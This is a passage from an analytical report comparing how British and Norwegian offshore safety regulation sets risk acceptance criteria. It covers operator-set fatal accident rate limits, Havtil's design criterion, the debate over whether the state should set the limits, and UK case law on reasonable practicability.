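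Once HSE accepts a safety case, the operator's commitments in it become legally binding. Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, explained that an operator could be prosecuted for failing to follow the procedures described in its safety case, and called the arrangement "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". By contrast, if Alder ignores its 3% limit, it owes its auditor a corrective action plan.

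Operating without an accepted case is also an offence, although submitting a late or incomplete one is not. Even when a company commits this offence, HSE tells its inspectors to start from an improvement notice, which orders the company to fix the fault by a deadline, and then to consider whether wider factors call for a different response.

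## Norwegian petroleum: the law tells operators to set the criteria

Norwegian regulations, unlike British ones, require offshore operators to set risk acceptance criteria and then meet them whatever the cost. The regulator is the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority.

### Section 9 of the Management Regulations

The duty comes from section 9 of the Management Regulations, which Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* reproduces with official guidance. The operator must set criteria for four kinds of harm:

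- risk to the workforce of a facility as a whole, and to groups of workers who face particular risk
- loss of an offshore facility's main safety functions, such as its escape routes
- acute pollution
- damage to third parties.

Section 9 contains no figures, so an operator could meet the first requirement with a maximum FAR of 10 for everyone on the platform and 20 for the drilling crew. But it must meet all four requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to consider harm to outsiders, but not to set a separate limit for it.

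According to the guidance, each criterion must set an upper limit on acceptable risk and be useful for making decisions. A company that runs a mobile rig must set criteria for its own area of responsibility, as the operator does for the field. Operators with facilities in the same area should cooperate on the principles behind their criteria, so that the results are comparable and can support joint emergency plans.

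### From the Alexander Kielland disaster to the 1991 regulations

*Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation for the regulator, describes Norway's petroleum rules before 1980 as extensive, complicated and detailed. Several authorities wrote rules for their own areas without coordinating them, and some conflicted. Enforcing them took a great deal of inspection, and responsibility for safety seemed to some extent to have passed from the companies to the state.

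The detailed rules did not prevent frequent accidents. Workers died on the Norwegian continental shelf every year from 1974 to 1978. In 1980, the Alexander Kielland, a floating platform converted into living quarters, lost one of its five legs and capsized, killing 123 people. It remains the deadliest disaster in the Norwegian petroleum industry.

In September 1981 the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which regulated safety at the time, published guidelines for evaluating platform designs. They covered nine types of accident that could disable a platform's main safety functions. Designers had to keep the yearly chance of each type below one in 10,000 and the total below one in 1,000. Nine types just under their limit would add up to nearly nine in 10,000, which is close to the limit on the total.

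The state therefore wrote the first criterion itself and only later told companies to write their own. A 1985 law replaced many detailed rules with goals. It made production licence holders responsible for safety and the operator fully responsible for daily running. A 1991 regulation on risk analysis required operators to set safety goals and risk acceptance criteria, and to use systematic analysis to make sure they met them. The directorate reduced its 14 sets of safety regulations to four in 2001, but Vinnem finds that the duty to set criteria has hardly changed since 1991.

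This follows from the principle of internal control, under which the company must identify and control its own hazards while the state supervises its system for doing so. The company needs a documented management system that ensures it follows every requirement, and it must be able to prove that it does. Vinnem reports a common belief that the authorities could not define tolerable risk themselves, because the regulations make the licence holders and the operator jointly responsible for keeping risk low enough. On this view, a regulator that set the limit would take back some of the responsibility that the 1985 reform gave the companies.

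### What operators cannot choose

Section 11 of the Framework Regulations, which apply to the whole industry, sets some of the limits on an operator's freedom over its criteria. According to the guidance in Havtil's *§ 11 Risk reduction principles*, the minimum level of safety, including the operator's own acceptance criteria, "shall be met regardless of costs". Under ISO/IEC 42001, Alder's designated manager could apparently sign off a risk above Alder's own 3% limit, but a Norwegian operator cannot accept a risk that exceeds its own criteria.

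Even after meeting the criterion, the operator must reduce risk further unless the cost would be "significantly disproportionate" to the reduction, a test that resembles British ALARP. If too little is known about how a solution would affect safety, the operator must choose one that reduces the uncertainty. It must also replace hazards with less harmful alternatives.

Some technical requirements apply whatever a risk analysis shows. According to Vinnem, the two best known cover lifeboats and firefighting. Every installation under the petroleum regulations must have free-fall lifeboats (which drop into the sea from a ramp) with spare capacity, and firewater systems of a prescribed capacity. If an operator calculated that cheaper lifeboats would add only one death in 10,000 years, it would still have to fit the free-fall kind.

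The state has also kept a numerical criterion for the design of new platforms. It protects five main safety functions, which Havtil's *§ 7 Main safety functions* lists. During an accident, a platform must:

- stop the accident from spreading and injuring people outside the immediate fire area
- keep its main structure standing until everyone has left
- keep the rooms needed for fighting the accident in working order
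- keep its safe areas intact
- keep at least one escape route open from every area where there are people.

Under section 11 of the Facilities Regulations (Havtil, *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*), no accident or natural force with a yearly probability of one in 10,000 or more may cause the loss of any of these functions. Designers must calculate fire and explosion loads without assuming that firewater will reduce them.

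If a platform's designers find that a gas explosion strong enough to wreck the control room would happen once in 6,000 years, the design fails, because the control room is needed to fight the accident. The designers could strengthen the walls, or improve the ventilation so that less gas collects. If this reduced the frequency to once in 12,000 years, the design would pass, but the duty to reduce risk further would still apply.

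The limit applies separately to each kind of load, such as fires, explosions, ship collisions and storms, so it is less strict than it first appears (Heide 2023, *Safety regulation in the oil and gas industry*, a presentation by an official of the regulator). A platform facing nine kinds of load, each just under the limit, could lose a main safety function about once in 1,100 years. That is close to the British benchmark of one in 1,000 for the refuge, although the Norwegian figure covers more functions.

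### What a fatal accident rate of 10 allows

Each operator sets its own criteria for workers, but Vinnem found in 2021 that almost all of them capped the average risk on their production installations at a FAR of 10. For the most exposed group, most operators set a maximum of 20 and one set 25.

Offshore workers live where they work, so their exposure includes their time off. They worked 27.8 million hours on production installations in 2020. With 12 hours off for every 12 worked, that makes about 55.5 million hours of exposure. The number of deaths that would just reach the limit is

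10 × 55.5 million ÷ 100 million = 5.55 a year.

Vinnem's report instead equates the limit with about one death every second year. That would be right for a FAR of 1, so the report understates how many deaths the limit allows. Production installations had two fatal accidents between 2001 and 2020, the last in 2009. At the 2020 level of exposure, a FAR of 10 would have allowed 111 deaths over those 20 years.

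This comparison makes the industry look safer than it is, because no major accident had killed anyone on the Norwegian shelf for more than 35 years, but one still could. Vinnem and his co-author Røed therefore estimated a FAR that includes the risk of major accidents. They put it slightly above 1 for production installations and slightly above 2 for mobile drilling rigs. Even so, the limit for production installations is almost ten times the estimated risk.

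The same limit looks reasonable when converted into the yearly risk to one worker. Someone who spends a third of the year offshore is there for 2,920 hours, which gives

2,920 × 10 ÷ 100 million ≈ 3 in 10,000.

At a FAR of 20 the worker's risk would be about 6 in 10,000, and at 25 about 7 in 10,000. The upper boundary for workers set by HSE, the British regulator, is 10 in 10,000, so Norwegian companies that were free to choose their own limit chose a stricter one.

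It is harder to tell how strict the limit was by Norwegian standards when companies adopted it. According to Vinnem, risk in the industry was at least ten times higher around 1991 than in 2021, which would put it near a FAR of 10. But 13 people died on production installations between 1981 and 2000, whereas the limit would have allowed 111 at 2020's level of exposure. The death toll depends heavily on whether a disaster occurs. One like Piper Alpha, which killed 167, would have raised the total to 180 if it had struck a Norwegian production platform in that period.

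### Why the limit stayed where it was

Vinnem found that companies had not changed their limit for the whole workforce in more than 20 years, although statistics on fatal accidents suggested that risk had fallen almost tenfold. Other parts of the regulations support tightening the limit. Companies must continuously improve, and the guidance on section 7 in Havtil's *Guidelines regarding the management regulations* (2024) states that a company must set "higher goals" as it achieves its existing ones. But section 9 does not require an operator to lower an acceptance criterion when its risk falls.

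Companies have a good commercial reason to keep a high limit. Vinnem thinks they value the flexibility, because an unconventional design may protect workers less well than existing platforms do, or cost more to make equally safe. Abrahamsen and colleagues add that a company cannot foresee everything a criterion will require, yet must meet it regardless of cost.

For example, an operator might tighten its limit from a FAR of 10 to 2 and later discover that corrosion has raised the risk on an old platform to 3. It would then have to reduce the risk at any price or stop the activity. Under the old limit, it could have declined repairs whose cost was significantly disproportionate to the benefit. Because a self-set criterion is binding, companies are reluctant to set a demanding one.

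An operator also would not bear all the losses from a major blowout, which could pollute the coast, harm other industries and kill people. Abrahamsen and colleagues conclude that criteria set by operators will not generally serve society's interests. Vinnem gives the Barents Sea as an example. A large spill there could be catastrophic for the environment and might lead politicians to close down the industry, so he argues that stricter environmental criteria would make sense even for the companies, though the companies have not proposed any.

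### The state's criterion becomes the stricter one

As risk fell well below the companies' limits, the state's design requirements came to constrain new platforms instead. Vinnem reports that by 2021 this had been true for many years. Abrahamsen and colleagues write that the criteria for workers formally apply in design work but have very little effect on decisions, because many are so lenient that the calculated risk never comes near them.

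If the gas explosion killed 10 of the 100 people on board once in 6,000 years, it would cause an average of 0.0017 deaths a year. With 100 people always on board, the platform has 876,000 hours of exposure a year, so the explosion would add only about 0.2 to the FAR. That is small compared with an operator's limit of 10, but under the state's criterion the same explosion is a reason to redesign the platform.

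The state's criterion can influence a design before anyone has finished the risk analysis. A contractor's job ends once the design is complete, so it may favour choices that save money during construction but cause problems later. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe how safety engineers argue for a more robust design by warning that the risk calculated in the explosion analysis might otherwise exceed one in 10,000. In other projects the analysis came too late to affect the main decisions and only confirmed that the design met the criterion.

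This protection may be weaker on platforms without permanent crews, because it is unclear how the criterion for main safety functions should apply to them. Companies have begun to install such platforms with few safety systems, and maintenance crews visit them a few times a year. The companies appear to reason that a high risk during a visit is tolerable because visits are short. Vinnem objects that visiting such platforms could become someone's main job.

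Suppose the risk during a visit is a FAR of 100. A worker who spends 100 hours a year on these platforms has a yearly risk of one in 10,000. A specialist who spends 1,500 hours there has a risk of 15 in 10,000, which is above HSE's boundary. A FAR limit of 10 would rule out both, because it restricts the risk per hour. An annual limit of one in 1,000 would rule out only the specialist's work. Section 9 lets the operator choose the measure, and that choice can matter as much as the number.

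### Who checks the criteria

No authority has to approve an operator's criteria before they take effect. When a company develops a new field, the authorities approve only one document, its plan for development and operation. After that they give consent for activities without approving the documents behind them. The regulator could raise objections when it comments on the plan, but Vinnem found its comments on two projects very brief, with no mention of important uncertainties in the chosen designs. He acknowledges that officials may have raised such points privately.

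A consultancy usually produces the risk analysis. The engineering company designing the platform reviews it, and the operator then approves it. For load-bearing structures and for maritime systems, which keep a floating installation stable, Havtil's *§ 56 Load-bearing structures and maritime systems* requires an "organisationally independent party" to verify the analyses. It does not require this verification for the operator's risk limit for workers.

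In 2013 a government-appointed expert group that included Vinnem called the handling of major-accident risk the possible Achilles heel of the Norwegian system. It found that neither the regulations nor the regulator's practice provided for explicit approval of risk analyses or made them central to supervision. The group recommended much more emphasis on how companies applied their criteria and reduced risk.

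Norwegian companies do not have to keep records as full as those of British companies, so inspectors also find it harder to check whether a company has reduced risk beyond its criterion. Vinnem's firm reported in 2006 that some companies practised "negative ALARP", using cost-benefit analysis to avoid adopting measures that were already accepted practice. Heide observes that the industry tends to stop once the calculated risk is within the criteria, even though the regulations require companies to use analysis to understand and reduce risk.

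On the other hand, Norway measures the industry's safety more thoroughly than a certifier could. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) describes an annual survey that the authorities started after a dispute around 2000, when unions claimed that offshore safety was as bad as in the 1970s and managers claimed that it had never been better. Both sides accepted the survey's first results, and representatives of unions, employers and the authorities still approve each new report.

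Because major accidents are rare, the survey counts events that could have led to one, such as gas leaks and ships on a collision course. Analysts weight each event by the number of deaths they would expect from an event of that kind, then add up the weights and divide by the hours worked. If a year's events had a combined weight of 0.2 expected deaths over 50 million hours, the indicator would be 0.4 deaths per 100 million hours. The result depends on the analysts' judgement about the weights, but it can reveal a change in risk long before a disaster does.

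Events of this kind fell from about 100 a year shortly after 2000 to just under 40 around 2013, then stayed near that level for almost a decade. There were 26 in 2023, and it is too early to tell whether the drop will last. Vinnem suspects that cost-cutting after the fall in oil prices halted the improvement, though nobody has established a causal link. He also sees companies moving from continuous improvement to "good enough is good enough". One sign is that they increasingly reuse the risk assessments of platforms that have already gained acceptance.

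### Changing or breaking a criterion

An operator can change its own criteria, and section 9 does not expressly forbid loosening them. Raising a FAR limit from 10 to 15 would probably be hard to reconcile with the operator's duty to keep improving, but the regulations set no maximum for inspectors to cite. Only the state can change the one-in-10,000 design criterion or the technical requirements. It can also amend section 9, and Havtil's *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria* describes continuing work on how it might do so.

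The regulations require an operator to meet its own criterion regardless of cost, so an operator that exceeds the criterion also breaches the regulations. Alder would only have to satisfy its certifier, whereas a Norwegian operator answers to an authority that can order repairs and impose fines. In 2018 the regulator used its power to issue orders over faults in safety-critical equipment on the Goliat platform, although that case did not depend on a risk criterion. In Havtil's *Årsrapport 2024*, the regulator's director, Anne Myhrvold, says the system depends on trust in the companies, but adds that this trust must not become naive and that nobody should underestimate the regulator's power to impose sanctions.

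Operators are unlikely to face those sanctions for exceeding the limits on risk to workers. The estimated FAR on production installations averages just over 1, and the companies chose a limit of 10, so the average risk could rise to almost ten times its current estimate before exceeding the limit. Until then, the regulator would have to rely on the duty to reduce risk further, for which it has no number.

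## The dispute over moving Norwegian criteria from operators to the state

Norwegian researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether operators should write their own risk acceptance criteria. *Use of risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian offshore industry* (Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues, 2004) already discussed the dilemmas of using such criteria and how they fit with ALARP. Since then, some researchers have wanted the state to set the limits, and others have wanted no fixed limits. Defenders of the present system reply that the company that knows the hazard should set the limit.

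### Why a company's limit differs from society's

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, base their case on expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Two decision-makers who agree on every probability can still choose differently if the outcomes affect them differently. Abrahamsen and Aven conclude that if Norway uses criteria at all, the authorities should set them, because criteria written by the industry would not generally serve society as a whole.

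In an invented example of this reasoning, an operator is choosing a well design. A blowout would cost 40 billion kroner, of which the operator would pay 10 billion for lost equipment, clean-up and compensation. Fishermen, coastal towns, other oil companies and the families of dead workers would bear the rest. For simplicity, the operator and society both want the lowest expected monetary cost. The last three columns are in millions of kroner a year.

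| Design | Yearly chance of a blowout | Safety cost | Operator's total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Improved | 1 in 4,000 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Best | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

Each total is the safety cost plus the expected loss from a blowout. For the improved design, the operator's expected loss is 10 billion ÷ 4,000, or 2.5 million, and the safety cost of 5 million brings the total to 7.5 million. The operator prefers the improved design, while society prefers the best one. A limit based on the operator's preference would therefore allow blowouts two and a half times as often as one based on society's.

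Because Norwegian operators must meet their own limits at any cost, this operator would probably set a limit even laxer than one in 4,000. Gerhard Ersdal, an official at the regulator, accepts this reasoning, and in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?* he calls weak criteria "the right choice from a business perspective".

### Liability, reputation and what the state knows

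The example depends on the operator paying only a quarter of the cost. If the law made it pay all 40 billion, its totals would equal society's and it would choose the best design. Liability does not have to be complete, however. The best design costs 4 million a year more than the improved one and lowers the yearly chance of a blowout by 0.00015, so the operator would switch once it expected to lose more than

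4 million ÷ 0.00015 ≈ 27 billion kroner.

Liability works only if the operator can pay. Suppose a small company has 2 billion kroner and no insurer or partner to cover the rest. It cannot lose more than 2 billion, so its totals are 2 million for the basic design, 5.5 million for the improved one and 9.2 million for the best. It chooses the basic design, however much a court might order it to pay. This may have become a bigger concern on the Norwegian shelf. Vinnem reports that large international companies ran all the production installations in 2001, but most of today's operators arrived after 2005, when the state introduced a refund scheme for exploration to attract more companies. He describes the newcomers as small and medium-sized European energy companies and investment funds.

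Reputation could also narrow the gap. If the operator expected a blowout to cost it another 17 billion in lost licences and business, it would choose the best design without legal pressure. The evidence that companies think this way is weak. According to Vinnem, environmental risk appears no lower, and perhaps somewhat higher, in the Norwegian and Barents Seas than in the North Sea, despite the threat of a political shutdown after a large spill there. Environmental risk has also not fallen as clearly as the risk to workers. A shutdown would ruin the operator's competitors too, and the operator has no reason to count their losses as a cost.

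The state has to know enough to set a good limit. If the best design actually cost 14 million a year instead of 9 million, its total cost to society would be 18 million, against 15 million for the improved design, and a limit of one in 10,000 would waste 3 million a year. The operator knows the true cost better than the regulator does and has a reason to exaggerate it.

The state also has aims other than safety. In 2020 the Norwegian parliament gave new petroleum projects favourable tax terms to keep up activity during the pandemic. The expected utility argument is therefore convincing about which way the companies' criteria err, but it does not show that a criterion set by the state would be close to the right one.

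### The case for having no fixed limits

Abrahamsen and Aven's conclusion applies only if criteria are worth having, and Aven had already argued that they are not. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) proposed a system with no predefined limits, in which companies would judge safety measures by their cost-effectiveness in a wide sense. This went against the common view in Norway that risk analysis made no sense without criteria to compare the results with. The proposal resembles ALARP, though they did not intend it as a direct copy of British practice.

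A fixed limit can direct safety spending to where it prevents fewer deaths. Suppose a company has 10 million kroner for safety, which it could spend on either of two platforms. One platform is slightly over its limit, and the money would bring it under and avert 0.01 expected deaths. The other is well under its limit, but the same money there would avert 0.05. The limit forces the company to spend on the first platform, although spending on the second would prevent five times as many expected deaths. Ersdal similarly warns that criteria can lead companies to cut other safety investments, with a negative effect overall.

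One good reply is that the company chose the 10 million budget, and a regulator might prefer it to spend 20 million and fix both platforms. Another is that a limit protects individuals. Workers on the first platform could reasonably object to bearing an excessive risk because someone else's was cheaper to reduce.

Vinnem no longer supports abolishing the criteria. He writes that the proposal, which he and Aven repeated in a 2007 book, suited a time when a few large operators were willing to pay extra for safety.

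### The reply from internal control

Internal control already makes the operator responsible for its hazards, and on this view the operator should also set the risk limit. It designed the platform, holds the maintenance records and knows what each improvement would cost, whereas the state would be setting a limit for equipment it understands less well.

The reply is a stronger argument for letting operators estimate risk than for letting them decide how much is acceptable. An engineer who knows a valve is better able to calculate the chance of a blowout, but she has no special authority to decide how much risk a fisherman on the coast should bear. Knowledge of costs does matter when choosing a limit, but the operator could give that information to a regulator, who would then decide.

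In their 2020 evaluation for the regulator, Abrahamsen and colleagues recognise that society's larger losses from accidents suggest it should define the minimum level of safety. They also recognise that internal control favours leaving this to operators. Vinnem criticises the evaluation for treating state intervention as impossible. He notes that another Norwegian authority, the Directorate for Civil Protection, has already published tolerance limits from society's point of view. The petroleum regulator's own limit of one in 10,000 for the loss of a platform's main safety functions is further evidence that state limits and internal control can coexist, since operators remain fully responsible for the platforms it applies to.

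### The four regimes compared in 2023

The regulator asked Proactima, the consultancy behind the 2020 evaluation, to compare the options. Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Risikoakseptkriterier*, describe four regimes:

- **No required criteria.** The state sets general goals, and companies argue that their risk is low enough by comparison with established standards, good practice and available technology. They may still use numerical limits if they find them helpful.
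- **A few criteria set by the state.** The state keeps some limits, such as the one for main safety functions, but operators no longer have to write their own.
- **Criteria set by operators, as now.** Companies would have to justify the form and level of their limits and take more account of uncertainty.
- **Stricter levels demanded by the state.** The state specifies how strict the operators' limits must be and tightens them over time. Operators present their limits with reasons and document their efforts to reduce risk more fully.

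The team rated each regime on 14 attributes, on a five-step scale from a major advantage to a major disadvantage. The attributes included whether the regime encourages continuous improvement, whether outsiders can follow the decisions, whether it leaves room for cooperation with unions, and how much expertise the regulator needs.

The team also considered four test cases for the attribute of keeping people safe. Knowledge is weak in the early choice of concept for an unstaffed platform that crews reach by ship and gangway, and strong in the detailed design of a platform, including its explosion walls. It is moderate in the other two cases, extending the life of an old installation and carrying out a maintenance job.

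If criteria were not required, companies could adapt to new designs and consider every aspect of a risk, but outsiders would find decisions harder to understand, and poor analysts could do more damage. Stricter state limits would be easy to explain to the public, but companies would struggle to manage limits that differed between installations and changed often. The present system needs little or no new regulation, but it can leave unclear whether a manager made a decision or a consultant's calculation determined it.

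Aven and colleagues found that no regime was clearly best. The choice depends on how the attributes are weighted, and they declined to assign weights because doing so is a value judgement. They suggested that companies would probably prefer the regime without required criteria, while society and the authorities might want firmer control. They also noted that a near tie could be a reason to keep the existing system, since changing the regulations takes time and carries risks.

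This finding is weaker than it may sound because it depends on the consultants' own judgements, reached in workshops. They acknowledge that another team could have rated the regimes differently, and that stricter state limits would have scored better if they had assumed that risk is an objective quantity that analysts can estimate precisely. Aven had also been arguing against fixed limits for 18 years.

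Better evidence would be hard to obtain. At a seminar held by the regulator, Haugen (2021) observed that the effects of a regulatory decision take years to appear, and that the industry is changing in the meantime. People therefore have to rely largely on hypotheses about whether the system works.

### How a limit can freeze safety

Aven and colleagues write that the present approach "cements" the level of safety. A limit is supposed to mark the highest risk a company may run, but in practice it can become the level at which the company stops trying to reduce risk. If the limit is one in 1,000 and the analyst calculates one in 8,000, the analyst reports that the platform has passed, and nobody has to ask whether a cheap change would lower the risk to one in 20,000. In its brief for the 2020 evaluation, the regulator complained that many analyses only confirmed what everyone already knew,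 that the risk was far below the limit.

A duty to keep reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) should prevent this, but it has not worked well in Norway. Ersdal explains that ALARP depends on someone being motivated to look for good measures. Companies often use calculations of expected present value instead, which he thinks shifts the emphasis from protection to growth.

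The state could also tighten the limit regularly. Aven and colleagues accept that this would encourage improvement, especially for conventional designs, but they fear that companies would manipulate the numbers. Strict limits might improve the worst installations but hold back the best by directing money towards whatever the limit measures. They could also block unusual solutions. The team's example, from outside the oil industry, is Easee, whose electric-car charger was innovative but did not follow existing standards.

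These concerns are reasonable, but the fear of number games is a poor argument for leaving limits with the operators, because an operator can play the same games with a limit it wrote itself. The present limits are also so far above the estimated risk that the state could tighten them considerably before they constrained a well-designed platform.

### Numerical limits where knowledge is weak

Another objection to numerical limits, whoever sets them, is that they treat an estimate of one in 20,000 the same whether it rests on decades of data or on a few engineers' guesses. In Ersdal's practical test, knowledge is strong if separate teams get the same result when they are free to choose their methods and data. It is of medium strength if they agree only when someone prescribes the methods and data, as the Dutch state did with its software. Where knowledge is weak, the analysis can help people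 understand the risks and compare alternatives, but it cannot produce a dependable number.

Suppose two teams analyse a new kind of unstaffed platform against a risk limit of 1 in 10,000. One team calculates a risk of 1 in 20,000 and the other calculates 1 in 2,000. Whether the platform meets the limit depends on which team the operator hired.

Abrahamsen and colleagues conclude that numerical upper limits are useful only where knowledge is fairly strong. If it is very strong, as with familiar technology, the state or the industry can specify the solution directly, for example by requiring a type of wall that has worked on similar platforms. If the problem is entirely new, companies should gather more knowledge and make the platform robust enough to withstand events nobody predicted.

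For complex cases in between, they suggest a criterion without a number. The company would have to argue that its risk is no higher than the level established in the industry today, taking account of possible events, safety barriers, uncertainty and the strength of its knowledge. This would account properly for uncertainty, but because it ties safety to today's level, it could stop safety from improving, as a numerical limit does.

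Vinnem thinks the argument from weak knowledge goes too far. New designs often combine familiar components, for which failure data exist, and companies usually test new technology thoroughly before they use it. Where uncertainty remains, an analyst can make cautious assumptions or leave a larger margin below the limit. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the operator might have to show a calculated risk of one in 100,000 to satisfy a limit of one in 10,000. Both teams' estimates for the unstaffed platform would fail that stricter test.

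A margin protects workers when analysts are unsure, but it may rule out a new design that is safe. Someone must also judge how wrong the estimate could be, which is difficult for the same reasons as making the estimate. Vinnem adds that when a company compares two designs, uncertainties common to both cancel out. This helps the company choose the safer design but does not show whether either is safe enough.

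### Vinnem's ranking

According to Havtil, Vinnem wrote his 2021 report on his own initiative to supplement Proactima's evaluation. He ranked stricter state requirements first. The regulator could specify a level for the operators' limits, either as a number or by linking it to accident statistics. For example, a cap on the average risk to workers at twice the current estimate would be about a fifth of the usual limit.

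In his view, perhaps the simplest version would use the plan for development and operation, the one document the authorities approve for a new field. The operator would have to include its criteria, its reasons for them and its principles for revising them during the field's life. If the regulator found the criteria too lax, the plan would not be approved. The operator would still write its own criteria, but the state could reject them, which it cannot do at present.

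His second choice was to leave the regulations alone and supervise companies more firmly, so that they could not keep the same limits for decades. The regulator could do this within months, while new regulations would probably take years, but firmer supervision would have a weaker legal basis. His third choice was a regime with only the state's design criteria, which would mostly formalise existing practice. The regulator would then have to settle how those criteria apply to unstaffed platforms.

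Vinnem advised against dropping the criteria altogether. He argues that the industry has focused much more on costs since the oil price fell from about 120 dollars a barrel towards 20 after 2013, and that the general duties to improve safety and reduce risk already have little influence. He sees no reason why they would work better on their own. Without limits, the regulator would have to judge every case separately, and companies would find its decisions harder to predict. An inspector can easily disagree with a company's overall conclusion, but needs much more time to show where the reasoning went wrong.

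Vinnem accepts that the British regime works reasonably well without requiring criteria. He thinks this is partly because Britain keeps fuller records of risk reduction and ALARP has a firmer legal basis in its courts. Norway would therefore have to strengthen its rules on risk reduction before it could safely copy the British approach.

However, he recommended waiting for government studies due in 2022, testing small adjustments first and avoiding major reform before 2030, by which time he expected few new fields. This advice is hard to reconcile with his ranking, because new fields are the best opportunity to demand stricter limits, and waiting would let many of the last ones go ahead under the old system.

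### What the regulator has decided

Havtil does not appear to have chosen any of the four regimes. It describes the 2023 comparison as part of the basis for its further work on acceptance criteria, including how it words the requirements.

Havtil has since proposed other changes to the Management Regulations, which contain the operators' duty to set criteria. Its consultation letters for 2025 and 2026, both titled *Høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten*, do not mention acceptance criteria. In the 2026 letter, which set a deadline of 1 October for comments, the changes to the Management Regulations concern environmental reporting, including a final report when a field closes. Havtil expected none of the 2026 proposals to have significant economic or administrative consequences, and moving the criteria to the state would hardly fit that description. A few days after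 the 2026 letter, it issued *Revidert høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten* (2026) to add guidance on new technology that it had left out by mistake.

Changing the rules might affect companies' practice less than either side expects. Ersdal thinks the authorities can choose a regime but have only limited control over how companies respond, and that most companies would probably carry on much as they do today. If the state abolished the duty to set criteria, operators could keep their existing limits out of habit. A stricter limit set by the state would make it harder to keep existing practices, provided inspectors were willing to enforce it.

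## Legal safety duties that a certificate does not discharge

Norwegian law makes an operator's own risk limit binding. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 instead requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, without setting a limit. If HSE prosecutes an employer, a criminal court decides whether it met this duty. The duty is the same whether or not the company has an ISO certificate.

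### The duty, the offence and the burden of proof

Under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, employers in any industry must protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires them to run their businesses in a way that does not expose other people to health or safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable.

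Section 3 applies well beyond factories. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police under it over the fatal shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man, by officers hunting a suicide bomber. The offence does not require anyone to be hurt. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a possible danger was enough. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* gives inspectors the same guidance, provided the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

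Section 33 makes a breach of these duties a crime. The maximum penalty is an unlimited fine and two years in prison, according to Designing Buildings' *Health and safety at work etc act 1974*.

Section 40 then requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, which is unusual in criminal law. The prosecution still has to prove that the employer exposed someone to a risk. ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023) explains that the employer must prove its part on the balance of probability, the lower standard that courts use in civil cases. When an MP asked in 1975 for the burden to move to the prosecution, the minister, Harold Walker, refused, arguing that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). The employer also knows better than a prosecutor which measures it rejected and what they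 would have cost.

Suppose pedestrians and forklift trucks share an aisle in the imaginary factory that acts on hazards scoring above 15. The managers score the aisle at 12, record the score and do nothing. A truck then crushes a worker's foot, and HSE prosecutes. A barrier would have cost £3,000, and similar factories have them. The managers can show they applied their own criterion correctly, but the court asks why they did not buy the barrier. A good ISO 45001 auditor might have asked the same question, because the standard also calls for safety measures below the threshold, though only a court can convict.

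Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, give the Act much of the credit for a fall in deaths at work from more than 650 a year to below 200, though they accept that other trends may have contributed. Mining and heavy industry also shrank over those decades, so the Act's share is hard to isolate.

### Two rock falls

The test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Joseph Edwards was walking along an underground roadway at Marine Colliery when a large part of the side wall fell and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay with no timber supports, and it contained a hidden "glassy slant", a layer of slippery material that does not bind to the rock beside it. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the owner had to make every such roadway secure unless it could prove that this was not reasonably practicable.

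In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith described putting the risk on one side of a pair of scales and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner escapes liability only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. The Coal Board had not shown this, so Edwards's widow won.

Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham*, the mine owner won a similar case. The roof had fallen because of an unusual geological condition that nobody could have detected beforehand. The owner could have propped every roof in the mine, but the judges found this unreasonable because the danger was very rare, the expense was considerable, and the props would have given only partial protection and a false sense of security. One of the judges, Lord Keith, doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice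 could settle every case. The legal test is therefore less mechanical than the cost-benefit ratios that HSE's inspectors use as a starting point.

### How far accepted practice protects an employer

Employers often defend a risk by pointing out that their whole industry accepts it. The UK Supreme Court examined this defence in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a civil case about the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the Factories Act 1961.

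Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years the noise there was about 85 decibels, and it slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice gave 90 decibels as the maximum for an eight-hour day. Sound energy doubles with every three decibels, so the code permitted about three times the energy that reached Mrs Baker's ears. The code included a warning that its limit would not remove all risk.

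In a 1982 memo, Pretty Polly, another employer in the case, put a worker's risk of hearing damage after 40 years at 10% for exposure to 85 decibels and 21% for 90. The figures came from a 1975 ISO standard, which gave a formula for predicting hearing loss but left the tolerable level of risk to "competent authorities".

The Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that an ordinary employer could rely on the official limit until the end of the 1980s, so Mrs Baker lost. The Court of Appeal had read the statute more strictly. Lady Justice Smith could not see why an official view that a risk was "acceptable" should affect what an employer could practicably do about it. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, replied that weighing risk against cost already implies that some risk is acceptable, and that current standards determine how much. He thought her approach would require employers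 to deal with every risk above a trivial one unless the cost was prohibitive.

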